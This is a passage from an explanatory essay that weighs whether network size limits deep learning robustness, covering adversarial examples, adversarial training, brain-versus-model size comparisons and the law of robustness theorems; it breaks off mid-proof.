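# Whether parameter count and network size limit the robustness of deep learning models

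## What size and robustness mean, and the three claims at issue

A deep learning model is a network of simple computing elements, arranged in layers, whose behaviour depends on numbers that training adjusts to fit examples. Such models classify images, transcribe speech, and write text and computer programs. Robustness is how well a model's performance holds when chance, a change of setting or an adversary alters its inputs. Poor robustness is a known weakness of these models. A network that labels ordinary photographs almost perfectly can fail on altered copies that look the same to a person.

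Two of the proposed explanations concern how the networks are built. One is that they are too small, since even the largest published models have far fewer parameters (adjustable numbers) than a human brain has synapses (connections between neurons). The other is that a network usually produces its answer in one run through a fixed number of steps and cannot check or revise it. Neither explanation can be tested without first defining how size is measured and what counts as a failure.

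### Units, parameters and the forward pass

The basic element of a network is the unit, or artificial neuron. ("Neuron" alone is best kept for the biological cell.) A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. In a fully connected layer, every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2018) describes the weights as playing the role of synapses, and comparisons between networks and brains often match one parameter to one synapse.

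*Mathematical Introduction to Deep Learning* (2023) gives the example of a network with three inputs, a layer of six units, a layer of three, and one output unit. It has 3 × 6 + 6 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 39 weights and one bias for each of the ten units after the input, for 49 parameters in all. Doubling the width of every layer doubles the units but quadruples the weights, to 156, so widening a network adds parameters much faster than units.

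A computer calculates the values of the network's first hidden layer (a hidden layer is any between input and output), uses them to calculate the next, and continues until it reaches the output (*Introduction to Machine Learning for the Sciences*, 2021). This is called a forward pass. The number of layers fixes the number of steps, so easy and hard inputs get the same number. Recurrence removes this restriction by feeding the network's activity back into it for further steps.

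### Four quantities that go by the name of size

Besides parameters and units, "size" can refer to training compute, the arithmetic done during training, or to inference-time compute, the arithmetic needed to answer one input after training. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) applies this rule to a Llama language model with 6.7 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of text, which gives about 4 × 10²² operations. Training the same model on ten times as much text would take ten times the compute without adding any parameters.

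In a conventional, "dense" network, every forward pass uses every parameter, so the parameter count also determines how much computation a pass takes. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters on each token. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes a design in which a set of expert sub-networks replaces a dense block of the model, and a gating function sends each token to only a few of them. Mixtral 8x7B, an early open example, has 47 billion parameters and uses about 13 billion on any one token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that computation per token depends on the number of parameters used, while the memory needed depends on the total.

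Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, takes the design much further. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) ranks it as the largest release with public weights up to that time, and the announcement on the company's Kimi site gives 2.8 trillion parameters, with 16 of 896 experts in use at once. According to the model card, *Kimi K3*, 92 of the model's 93 layers hold experts, and each expert has 3,072 hidden units, so the experts contain about 253 million units in total. A single token passes through about 4.5 million of these, plus about half a million in two always-on shared experts per layer. The dimensions in *GC-MoE K3* (2026) imply about 33 million weights for each of the 896 experts, so the experts hold roughly 2.7 of the 2.8 trillion parameters, and any given token uses one expert in 56.

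| Model | Parameters in total | Active per token | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47 billion | 13 billion | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 49–52 billion | about 5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |

The Mistral figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, and the DeepSeek figures come from the developer's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Which of these models is bigger depends on the column. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 50% more parameters than Mistral Large 4 but uses about the same amount of computation per token. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has six times as many parameters as Mixtral but activates no more per token.

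Estimates of training compute should also use active parameters. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, which the rule of thumb converts to about 10²⁵ operations when N is the active parameter count. Using the total count overestimates this by a factor of 33, because idle experts do no arithmetic. Computation per answer also varies within a single model. In V4-Pro's maximum-effort mode, the same parameters produce a longer stretch of reasoning before the reply. At roughly two operations per active parameter, each token requires about 100 billion operations, so a reply that takes 20,000 tokens of reasoning requires about a thousand times as much computation as one that takes 20.

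Larger models are usually also trained on more data and with more compute. If size, data and compute all increase together, a comparison of robustness does not show which of them caused the difference.

### Four kinds of failure

Random corruption is unintentional damage to an input, such as sensor noise, blur or compression artifacts. Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the undamaged inputs it receives in use. For example, a medical classifier may be given scans from another hospital's machine, or a driving system trained on daytime footage may be used at night.

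An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a model err. Random noise tests the model at random points near an input, whereas an adversary searches for the nearby point where the model does worst. A model can do well on average across these points and still do terribly at the worst one. The search need not be malicious. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that a function which judges natural inputs correctly almost every time is still unsafe as the target of an enormous automated search, because the search will favour unnatural inputs on which the function may behave differently.

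Reliability, or how consistently a system succeeds when it repeats or prolongs a task, is separate from resistance to altered inputs, since it can break down even when the input stays the same. Language models commonly choose their words partly at random, so the same request may succeed once and fail the next time. Small error rates also compound over long tasks. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, and errors are independent and can't be corrected, a 100-step task succeeds only 37% of the time. A system that detects and corrects its errors can do far better, which is one reason to doubt that reliability over long tasks and resistance to altered images have a single cause.

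### One adversarial example by hand

A linear classifier is the simplest kind that an adversary can fool. Suppose one has 1,000 inputs, each between 0 and 1, and gives each input a weight of either 0.1 or -0.1, with some of each. It multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results to get a score, then answers "cat" if the score is above zero and "dog" if it is below. Suppose a certain picture scores 2, which makes it a fairly clear "cat".

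The adversary may change each input by at most 0.03. To lower the score, he decreases every input that has a positive weight and increases every input that has a negative one. Each change lowers the score by only 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.003, but all 1,000 together lower it by 3, from 2 to −1, and the answer becomes "dog". *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general formula for the change in score, ε × m × n, where ε is the permitted change per input, m the average size of a weight and n the number of inputs.

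Random changes of the same size have almost no effect. If a coin toss decides the direction of each shift, most of the shifts cancel, and the score typically moves by 0.003 × √1,000, or about 0.09. That is about a thirtieth of the change the deliberate attack produces. The gap widens with more inputs because the worst-case change grows with the number of inputs, n, while the typical random change grows only with √n. Good results under random noise are therefore poor evidence that a model can resist an adversary.

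A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest rate at which its output can change as its input changes. For this classifier it is 1,000 × 0.1 = 100 (taking the size of an input change to be the largest shift in any one input), and 0.03 × 100 gives the 3 again. A function with a small constant is smooth, meaning that small changes to its input cannot change its output much. Increasing the number of inputs to ten thousand would make the constant ten times larger if the weights stayed at 0.1, but would leave it unchanged if they fell to 0.01. Extra parameters make a model more robust only if training uses them to make the function smoother.

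A deep network has no single list of weights from input to score, so the adversary uses the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each input would increase the network's error, and shifts every input by ε in that direction. Goodfellow and his co-authors named this the fast gradient sign method and argued that it works because deep networks behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes that explanation on the grounds that networks behave less linearly along the direction of attack than along random ones. The hand calculation is exact for linear classifiers but only an intuition for deep networks.

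### Training against the adversary

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training procedure. Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average error on the examples small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replace each example's error with the worst error an adversary could cause near that example:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

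Here θ stands for the parameters, x for an input, y for its correct label, δ for an alteration, S for the set of alterations the adversary may use, and L for the loss, a number that measures error. The inner maximum represents the attack, and the outer minimum represents training the network to withstand it. In work on small colour images, S often contains every alteration that changes each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so researchers approximate it with projected gradient descent. They take several small gradient steps towards higher loss and, after each step, bring the image back inside S. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a round of training with ten such steps takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary round for a network of the same size. Even an exact solution would protect only against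 the alterations in S.

### How to measure a loss of accuracy

Researchers usually measure robustness by robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a specified attack of limited strength. The result is only an upper bound on the model's accuracy under the worst attack within that limit, since a more effective attack may lower it. It means little unless the limit is stated.

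A study can accurately report that size helped, hurt or made no difference to robustness, depending on the measure it uses. The choice of measure often matters because larger models tend to start from higher accuracy. Suppose blurring the images cuts a large model's accuracy from 90% to 80% and a small model's from 60% to 54%. The large model is still far more accurate on the blurred images, but it has lost more percentage points, 10 against 6. As a share of original accuracy, the losses are nearly equal, at 11% and 10%. The large model's errors have doubled, while the small model's have risen by only 15%.

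Effective robustness is one attempt to compare models more fairly under distribution shift. It is the amount by which a model's accuracy on the shifted data exceeds what its ordinary accuracy predicts. If models that score 90% on familiar data generally score 80% on the shifted data, a model that scores 90% and 84% has an effective robustness of 4 points. A more accurate model has no effective robustness if its accuracy on the shifted data is only as high as its ordinary accuracy predicts.

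### The three claims

People who say that networks fail because they are too small may be making either of two claims. The argument about single-pass computation is a third.

The necessity claim is that a network needs a minimum number of parameters to be robust to a given kind and strength of alteration on a given task, and that this minimum is higher than ordinary accuracy requires. Mądry and his co-authors take this view of adversarial attacks. So did the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano in a 2018 exchange reproduced in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, where he guessed that the smallest network that classifies every slightly altered image correctly is bigger than the smallest that gets most of them right. One small network that withstood the same alterations as its large rivals would count heavily against the claim. The failure of small networks is only limited evidence for it, because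 a better training method might have found a robust small network. A theorem can rule out that possibility, and the "law of robustness" is an attempt at such a theorem for overparameterized networks, which have more parameters than they need to fit their training data. The claim could also be true but have no practical importance, if current models are already well above the minimum.

The sufficiency claim is that enlarging a network enough will bring its robustness up to a chosen standard, such as human robustness, without changing the kind of network or training. Christiano held a qualified version, that adversarial training would probably work given enough capacity and data. In their exchange, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, denied that any feasible amount of extra computing power would be enough. A large enough network can represent practically any function, including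 robust ones, but Goodfellow and colleagues note that this does not guarantee that training will find such a function. Evidence against sufficiency would be a scaling law (a fitted formula that predicts performance from model size, data or compute) that levels off below the standard, or a very large finished system that still fails on inputs no competent person would get wrong.

The single-pass claim is that a network that must answer in one forward pass stays fragile however many parameters it has, because it cannot recheck an uncertain first result. A commenter on the same essay suggested something similar, describing a large vision model as "raw perception without any kind of reflective error correction loop". It would count against the claim if a single-pass network became as robust as people through greater size or better training alone, or if extra steps brought no gain when parameters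 and total computation were held equal.

The phrase "at any size" is too strong when the number of steps is fixed. A recurrent network that runs for ten steps performs the same computation as a single-pass network ten times as deep whose layers repeat the same weights, so for any fixed number of steps, some larger single-pass network can do the same job. The claim is defensible if it means that a single-pass network's depth is fixed while inputs vary in difficulty, or that training rarely finds the deep equivalent. Language models also blur the distinction between single-pass and recurrent networks. Kimi K3 runs each token through a fixed 93 layers, but every token it writes becomes input for the next pass, so writing a long answer is already a kind of loop.

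## Brain and network sizes compared

A human brain has a few hundred trillion synapses, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. The synapse count is much less certain than it looks, and treating one synapse as equivalent to one parameter could be wrong by a large factor in either direction. The argument that networks fail because they are too small usually starts from this comparison. It holds that people cope well with blurred, tilted and badly lit pictures, so networks might too if they were as large as brains.

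### Counting neurons and synapses

Researchers know fairly well how many neurons the human brain has. Carlsmith (2020) cites a 2009 count by Azevedo and colleagues in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. They found 86.1 billion neurons, give or take 8.1 billion, in the average adult male brain, and about as many other cells. They identified the neurons by testing for NeuN, a protein that marks them.

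About 70 billion of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back that helps to coordinate movement. Only about 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer that handles much of seeing, speaking and planning. Nearly all the cerebellum's neurons are granule cells, which receive input through about five synapses each, or 350 billion in total. Its 15 million or so Purkinje cells are much larger, but even at 200,000 synapses each, the top of the reported range, they add only 3 trillion. On these figures, the cerebellum has four-fifths of the brain's neurons but less than 2% of its synapses, so the neuron count is a poor guide to the number of adjustable connections.

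Nobody has counted the synapses of a whole human brain, so AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* extrapolates from the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex. It starts from stereologic studies, which estimate the number of objects in a volume from thin slices. These studies give about 20 billion neurons in the neocortex with an average of 7,000 synapses each, or 1.4 × 10¹⁴ synapses.

AI Impacts extrapolates from the neocortex to the whole brain using two rough proxies, volume and energy use. The neocortex takes up about 80% of the brain's volume, so if synapses are spread evenly by volume, the whole brain has 1/0.8, or about 1.3, times as many as the neocortex. The neocortex uses 44% of the brain's energy, so if synapses are distributed in proportion to energy use, the multiple is 1/0.44, or about 2.3. These multiples give an estimate of 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses in the whole brain.

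That range covers only the uncertainty in the last step. Textbook figures for the cortex alone run from 0.6 to 2.4 × 10¹⁴, and applying the same two multipliers gives 0.8 to 5.5 × 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. A higher figure that is sometimes cited, 7 × 10¹⁴, is probably a mistake. It comes from multiplying the number of neurons in the whole brain by 7,000, but AI Impacts traced the 7,000 to a paper that gives it for the neocortex only.

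### A published model beside the brain

Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral released as a preview in October 2026, is a convenient comparison because its size is public, unlike the sizes of the leading closed models. It has 1.05 trillion parameters, of which about 49 billion are active per token.

The brain's 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses are about 170 to 300 times the model's total parameter count, and 3,700 to 6,500 times its 49 billion active parameters. The second comparison is uneven because it includes synapses that are idle at a given moment but leaves out idle parameters. Idle experts still store information from training, so the total parameter count is better for comparing capacity.

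The ratio of brain size to model size is also falling quickly. Mistral's previous large model had 675 billion parameters in total (Mistral, 2025), which gave a ratio of 270 to 470. For Kimi K3 the ratio is 64 to 114, or about 30 to 200 using the wider range of textbook figures. The gap for K3 is larger when neurons are compared with hidden units. K3's experts contain about 253 million hidden units, and the brain has roughly 340 times as many neurons.

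### Cats, bees and parts of the cortex

Yann LeCun, then the head of AI research at Meta, used the same kind of arithmetic to argue that size is not the main problem. *LLM vs. a cat?* (Language Log, 2024) quotes his remarks from the *Observer*. He estimated that a house cat has 800 million neurons with 2,000 synapses each, or 1.6 trillion synapses, and treated each synapse as equivalent to one parameter. By that measure, he said, the largest language models were perhaps the size of a cat's brain. Because a cat remembers, plans and understands the physical world better than those models did, he concluded that the field was "missing something conceptually big".

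In early 2024 that comparison relied on unconfirmed sizes for closed models. It now works with published sizes, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. The argument's claims about what the models cannot do describe the systems of early 2024 and would need retesting on current ones. The figure of 2,000 synapses per neuron is also open to question. At 7,000, the average for human neocortex, a cat would have 5.6 trillion synapses instead of 1.6 trillion, which is twice K3's parameter count.

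Several readers of Language Log objected that most of a cat's brain handles movement, sight, hearing and keeping the body running, which a language model does not have to do. The objection is fair, but it strengthens LeCun's conclusion. If only a tenth of the cat's brain is relevant, the models are already far larger than that tenth, and a shortage of parameters explains even less.

A half-joking unit called "beepower" applies the same idea to insects. One beepower is a billion parameters, roughly the number of synapses in a honeybee's mushroom bodies, which play a role in learning and memory. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, has 175 beepower, and a human neocortex has 140,000. The honeybee estimate comes from multiplying the mushroom bodies' neurons, about 140,000, by 7,000 synapses per neuron. The 7,000 is the human figure. Mice and people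 have similar numbers of synapses per neuron, so the estimate assumes that bees do too, but this is a guess.

Comparing a model with only the relevant part of the human cortex changes the picture again. The two areas best known for their role in language, Broca's and Wernicke's, make up perhaps 6% of it. Estimates for the main type of cortical neuron range from 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, and many other cortical neurons probably have fewer. At a cautious 1,000 for each of 16 billion neurons, the cortex has 16 trillion synapses and the language areas about 1 trillion, almost exactly the size of Mistral Large 4. By this reckoning language models caught up with the specialized language areas some time ago. On the stereologic figures the same areas have 8.4 trillion, and the models are still behind. (Language also draws on memory, perception and reasoning elsewhere in the brain, so 6% is probably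 too small a share.)

| What is counted | Synapses | Multiple of Mistral Large 4's parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Honeybee mushroom bodies | 1 billion | 0.001 |
| Cat brain, LeCun's figures | 1.6 trillion | 1.5 |
| Human cortex, 1,000 per neuron | 16 trillion | 15 |
| Human neocortex, 7,000 per neuron | 140 trillion | 130 |
| Whole human brain, AI Impacts | 180–320 trillion | 170–300 |

The two rows for the human cortex describe nearly the same tissue but differ by a factor of nine, almost entirely because of different assumptions about the number of synapses per neuron.

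### How much computation a brain does

Carlsmith's report concerns a different kind of size. He asked how many arithmetic operations per second would be enough to do everything the brain does, given the right software. He used four methods:

- The mechanistic method estimates the arithmetic needed to model the brain's signalling in enough detail to reproduce its performance. For example, if 10¹⁴ synapses each receive one signal a second, and modelling the effect of a signal takes ten operations, the total is 10¹⁵ per second.
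- The functional method takes a part of the brain that machines can already imitate, such as the retina, and scales up.
- The limit method starts from the brain's energy budget and uses Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy cost for erasing information, to work out an upper bound.
- The communication method, which he covers only briefly, uses the rate at which information moves around the brain.

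Carlsmith finds mechanistic estimates of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second plausible. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough to match the human brain's performance, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He describes the numbers as tentative back-of-the-envelope calculations, and notes that he is a philosopher by training and that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question. The estimates are of how much computation would be enough, so a more efficient method than the brain's might need far less.

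Mistral Large 4 performs about 10¹¹ operations per token, at two per active parameter, so a reply of 10,000 tokens takes about 10¹⁵. The brain performs that many in one second by Carlsmith's central estimate, and in 100 seconds or a hundredth of a second at the ends of his range. The gap is clearer for image classifiers. ResNet-152, a standard one, uses about 10¹⁰ operations per image. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second does 10,000 times as many in a tenth of a second, and one that performs 10¹³ per second does 100 times as many.

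Processing speed is probably not the obstacle. Carlsmith pointed out in 2020 that a processor costing about $10,000 could already do 10¹⁴ operations per second and that the Fugaku supercomputer could do 4 × 10¹⁷. Memory may be harder to supply. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich reported that storing the synaptic weights of his brain simulation would have taken 10,000 terabytes, so he had the program regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

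### Whether a synapse is worth one parameter

One way to test the equation is to count bits. If the strength of a synapse carries about five bits of recoverable information, a commonly quoted figure, the brain's synapses hold between 110 and 200 terabytes. Mistral's model takes up about 610 gigabytes when compressed to 4 bits per parameter, according to Lautier's *Mistral Large 4*. The brain then holds about 180 to 330 times as much, nearly the same ratio as before. At 16 bits per parameter the ratio would fall to between 50 and 100, but models usually lose little performance when compressed to 8 or even 4 bits, so most of the extra precision adds little. The choice of precision doesn't change the overall comparison much. Synapses also differ from stored weights in that their strength keeps changing on several timescales as the brain is used, while a model's weights normally stay fixed after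 training.

The more serious objection is that a neuron may do much more with its inputs than a unit does. Language Log objects to LeCun's arithmetic, arguing that a synapse, together with the branching cells it joins, is much more complicated than a parameter. For instance, synapses on the same branch of a neuron may amplify or block one another. Carlsmith lists further mechanisms that the usual picture leaves out, including chemicals that diffuse across groups of neurons, direct electrical contacts between cells, and possible contributions from glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. AI Impacts gives little weight to glia because their signals generally take seconds or more, far longer than a neuron's.

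Nobody yet knows how much this adds. Experimenters cannot record from or stimulate all of a neuron's synapses at once, so they do not know what function of its inputs a neuron computes. According to Carlsmith, some experts tend to accept simple models until evidence shows that more detail is needed, while others assume that the biological detail matters until someone shows that it can be left out.

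A more complex neuron need not have more adjustable parameters, though. Suppose every neuron combined its inputs by the same elaborate rule, fixed by its biology. Imitating one neuron with simple units might take thousands of parameters, but learning could still change only the neuron's own synapses. The brain would then do much more computation per synapse than a network of simple units does per parameter, but it would not store any more of what it learned. People who multiply the brain's "parameters" by a thousand because its neurons are complex are confusing the amount of computation with the capacity to store what is learned.

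Weight sharing matters more for vision. Most image classifiers are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. A layer with 64 input channels, 64 output channels and 3 × 3 filters has 3 × 3 × 64 × 64 = 36,864 weights. If it applies them at 56 × 56 positions, it makes about 116 million connections. The visual system cannot copy a synapse across positions, so it would need a separate one for each connection. Counting parameters therefore makes a convolutional network look thousands of times smaller than a brain circuit that does the same job.

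The comparison also depends on which part of the brain is used. Vision occupies something like 30% of the human cortex, or about 42 trillion synapses on the stereologic figures, while many image classifiers have 100 million parameters or fewer. The ratio is more than 400,000, far larger than the one for language models. Counting the classifier's connections instead of its parameters reduces the ratio to roughly 8,000, because ResNet-152's 10¹⁰ operations per image correspond to about 5 billion connections at two operations each. Part of the remaining gap exists because the visual cortex has a harder job, which includes handling motion and depth and guiding movement. Carlsmith discounts estimates based on the visual cortex partly because it is not clear what the region is doing.

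Image classifiers are smaller than the relevant part of the brain by every estimate here, though the gap varies by a factor of fifty depending on the method. When the comparison is limited to the brain's language areas, it is uncertain whether language models are smaller or larger.

### Gwern's proposal: oversized brains, trained differently

*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, is the fullest attempt to link brain size to robustness. GPT-3 has about 0.1 trillion parameters and the brain, very loosely, 100 trillion. On a common reading of neuroscience, each of the brain's parameters is worth thousands of a network's, which would suggest that GPT-3 knows and does less than a hundred-thousandth of what a brain does. Gwern finds a figure like a thousandth more plausible, but that would mean brains use their parameters very wastefully. Some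 people also get by with much smaller brains than others, and children can recover remarkably well after surgeons remove half the brain. Gwern concludes that brains are hugely overparameterized and suggests that this is why people generalize well and are hard to fool.

Gwern explains adversarial examples geometrically. Current networks divide the space of possible inputs with boundaries made of flat pieces, while the correct boundary is curved. Where the two boundaries differ, a slight change to an input can make the network misclassify it. Similarly, if a circle is approximated by a ten-sided polygon drawn inside it, the middle of each side falls short of the circle by 5% of the radius. With a hundred sides, the gap shrinks to 0.05%. In a space with thousands of dimensions, following a curved surface closely can require an enormous number of flat pieces, and therefore of parameters. Based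 on the law of robustness, Gwern suggests that models for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, are at least a hundred times too small, and that a model like GPT-3 might need 100 trillion parameters.

A dense model of that size, trained in the usual way, would need far more data and computing power than anyone has. Gwern therefore also proposes changing the training, starting with training it on a small, varied and heavily filtered body of text, perhaps 100 million words. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, would repeatedly rise to very high values and fall again, which he calls "catapulting". The high phases are meant to move the model away from solutions that rely on memorizing its examples, and the low phases to let it settle into better ones.

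The main precedent is grokking, which researchers found in small networks trained on simple arithmetic. The network first memorizes its training problems and gets nearly every new one wrong. If training continues long past that point, the network sometimes finds a general method and begins to solve new problems too. Penalizing large weights makes memorizing harder and grokking more likely. Gwern suggests that human childhood looks similar, with its long stretches of odd mistakes, sudden advances and almost complete forgetting of early events. A model trained this way would remember less trivia than current ones and might look like a failure for most of its training.

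Gwern rates the idea "unlikely" and proposes cheap tests to run before anyone builds a giant model. In one, researchers would set aside the hardest 0.1% of arithmetic problems and compare training recipes by how fast errors on those problems fall as models grow. In another, they would use an odd learning-rate schedule to "catapult" a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures, and see whether it resists adversarial attack without losing accuracy. He argues that almost no other theory predicts that such a schedule could make a small network robust, so a large improvement would be an important finding.

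That second test would not support the claim that robustness takes a huge network. Gwern notes that a tiny model might also be robust if training led it to the right solution. If a small catapulted network withstood attack, the result would show that training matters and would be strong evidence against that claim. He also expects that engineers could prune a finished catapulted model down to a much smaller one. If the pruned model stayed robust, the extra parameters would have been needed to find the solution, not to store it. The brain's synapse count might then reflect what learning requires and be weak evidence of how small a robust network can be.

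Large recent models do not settle the question either. Gwern wrote that there was essentially no research on language models above 10 trillion parameters, and Kimi K3 is well below that. It is also a mixture of experts, a design he thinks would tend to reduce a model's effective size. The essay's evidence is mostly a list of puzzles that his idea would explain, but several have other possible explanations. For example, human resistance to adversarial examples is less well established than it sounds. The most effective attacks on a network use its gradient, and nobody can compute the gradient of a person's brain, so people have never faced an attack of the same strength. Gwern rates the full proposal "unlikely", which seems about right. The narrower idea that training determines whether extra parameters improve robustness is much more plausible.

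### What a difference in count can show

Brains and networks differ in too many ways for size alone to explain the gap in robustness. Brains feed activity back through earlier stages, keep learning throughout life, and choose much of what they look at. Someone who read 250 words a minute without a break for 80 years would get through about 10 billion words, whereas DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens. The model saw about 20 tokens per parameter, while the reader would have at least 17,000 synapses per word. The reader's ratio fits Gwern's view that brains are overparameterized, but it fits equally well with a brain that learns mainly from sight, sound and action, or one that starts life with useful structure already in place.

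Comparisons among brains, which share the same basic materials, give the size explanation little support. A three-year-old may have about 10¹⁵ synapses, by one estimate that AI Impacts quotes, against 1 to 5 × 10¹⁴ in an adult, yet perception and judgement improve while the count falls. Small animals also do well with few neurons. Gwern himself mentions dragonflies, which home in on flying prey with the help of only 16 neurons that carry visual signals to the wings. A bee finds flowers in changing light and wind, and Kimi K3 is 2,800 times the size of a bee's mushroom bodies by the beepower count. None of these animals has faced a gradient-based attack, and their tasks are narrower than labelling any photograph or answering any question. But they show that coping with ordinary variation in the world does not always require a brain of human size.

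We may learn little about a brain even from a complete and exact count of its neurons and connections. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. Biologists have had a map of them since 1986, but as of Carlsmith's report, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of situations.

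## Theorems on how many parameters a smooth fit needs

Mathematicians can try to prove a minimum number of parameters for a robust network, which comparisons with brains cannot establish. The best-known attempt, the law of robustness, concerns networks that fit noisy training data with a smooth function, meaning one with a small Lipschitz constant. Fitting the data smoothly takes far more parameters than fitting them at all, by a factor of roughly the number of dimensions in the data.

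### The original conjecture

Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, studied networks with a single hidden layer of k units. Their data are n points scattered at random over a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, each labeled +1 or −1 by a coin toss. The labels follow no pattern, so a network can only memorize them. About n/d units are enough to do this. Each unit has d weights, so the network needs roughly one weight per label.

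They conjectured that for almost all such data sets, every network that fits the labels satisfies

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \;\ge\; c\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{k}}$$

where Lip(f) is the network's Lipschitz constant and c is a fixed positive number. (Distances here are ordinary straight-line ones, not the largest change to any single input.) Take 10,000 points in 100 dimensions and ignore c. A hundred units can memorize the labels, but the Lipschitz constant is then at least √100 = 10. To bring it down to 1 takes 10,000 units, which is one per data point and 100 times as many as memorizing needs.

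One unit per point is also enough. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere lie far apart, so each can have its own unit. The unit for point xᵢ computes 10 × ReLU(xᵢ·x − 0.9), where ReLU keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. At xᵢ the product xᵢ·x is 1, so the unit's output is 10 × 0.1 = 1. A short distance away the product drops below 0.9 and the output is zero. No two units are nonzero at the same input, so the whole network is never steeper than a single unit, whose Lipschitz constant is 10. If the conjecture is right, no other design can improve on this one by more than a constant factor.

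Bubeck and colleagues also trained networks on n random data points of increasing dimension d. With n units, the steepest slope they found stayed about the same. With only 10n/d units, it grew roughly in proportion to √d, as the conjecture predicts. They could prove the conjecture only in special cases, such as when there are about as many points as dimensions.

### The general theorem and its conditions

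A year later Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a version for almost any model with adjustable numbers, including deep networks. It counts parameters instead of units. Suppose a model with p parameters fits n examples in d dimensions, and its mean squared error on them is lower than the noise level σ² by a margin ε. Then, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors,

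$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\,\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

A two-layer network with k units has about kd parameters, so the bound again becomes √(n/k). A model needs about n parameters to fit the data, but about nd to fit it with a Lipschitz constant near 1. Below nd parameters, halving the Lipschitz constant takes four times as many parameters. The bound applies to every function the model can represent, so no training method can avoid it while its conditions hold.

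The noise level in the formula measures the part of the labels that the inputs do not determine. The theorem needs some noise, because otherwise the right answers might follow a simple smooth rule. If a picture's label depended only on whether its left half was brighter than its right, a small linear classifier could fit any number of pictures. Labelling mistakes are one source of noise. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) cites an estimate that about 3.3% of the labels in the most-cited datasets are wrong. If the labels are +1 and −1 and 3.3% of them are flipped at random, σ² is about 0.13. A network that reproduces every training label, mistakes included, has zero error, so ε is also 0.13 and the factor ε/σ is 0.36.

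The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function has nearly the same value at almost all of them. The standard example is points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. In 10,000 dimensions, a function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 typically differs from its average by only about 1/√10,000, or 0.01. The theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions, so the data may form clusters, such as one for each kind of object. Nobody has shown that photographs satisfy the condition. Bubeck and Sellke find it encouraging that the condition holds on many curved surfaces inside a larger space, since natural images may lie on such a surface.

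Finally, no weight may exceed some fixed power of n and d. Without this limit, a single parameter could replace millions, because one could list enough smooth functions to approximate all the others, then use one very large number to pick an entry from the list. Bubeck and Sellke use this trick to build a three-layer network that does not obey the law. The condition restricts little in practice, because a computer that stores a weight in 16 bits can give it only 65,536 different values.

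### Why few smooth functions fit random labels

The proof weighs the chance that one smooth function fits random labels against the number of functions a network can represent.

Suppose half the labels are +1 and half are −1, and we choose a function with Lipschitz constant L before seeing the data. By isoperimetry, the function stays close to its average at almost every point, so it can't be near +1 at many points and near −1 at many others. For at least one label, the chance that the function is close to it at a random point is at most about e^(−d/L²). About n/2 points have that label, so the chance that the function fits them all is at most about e^(−nd/L²), ignoring constants in the exponent.

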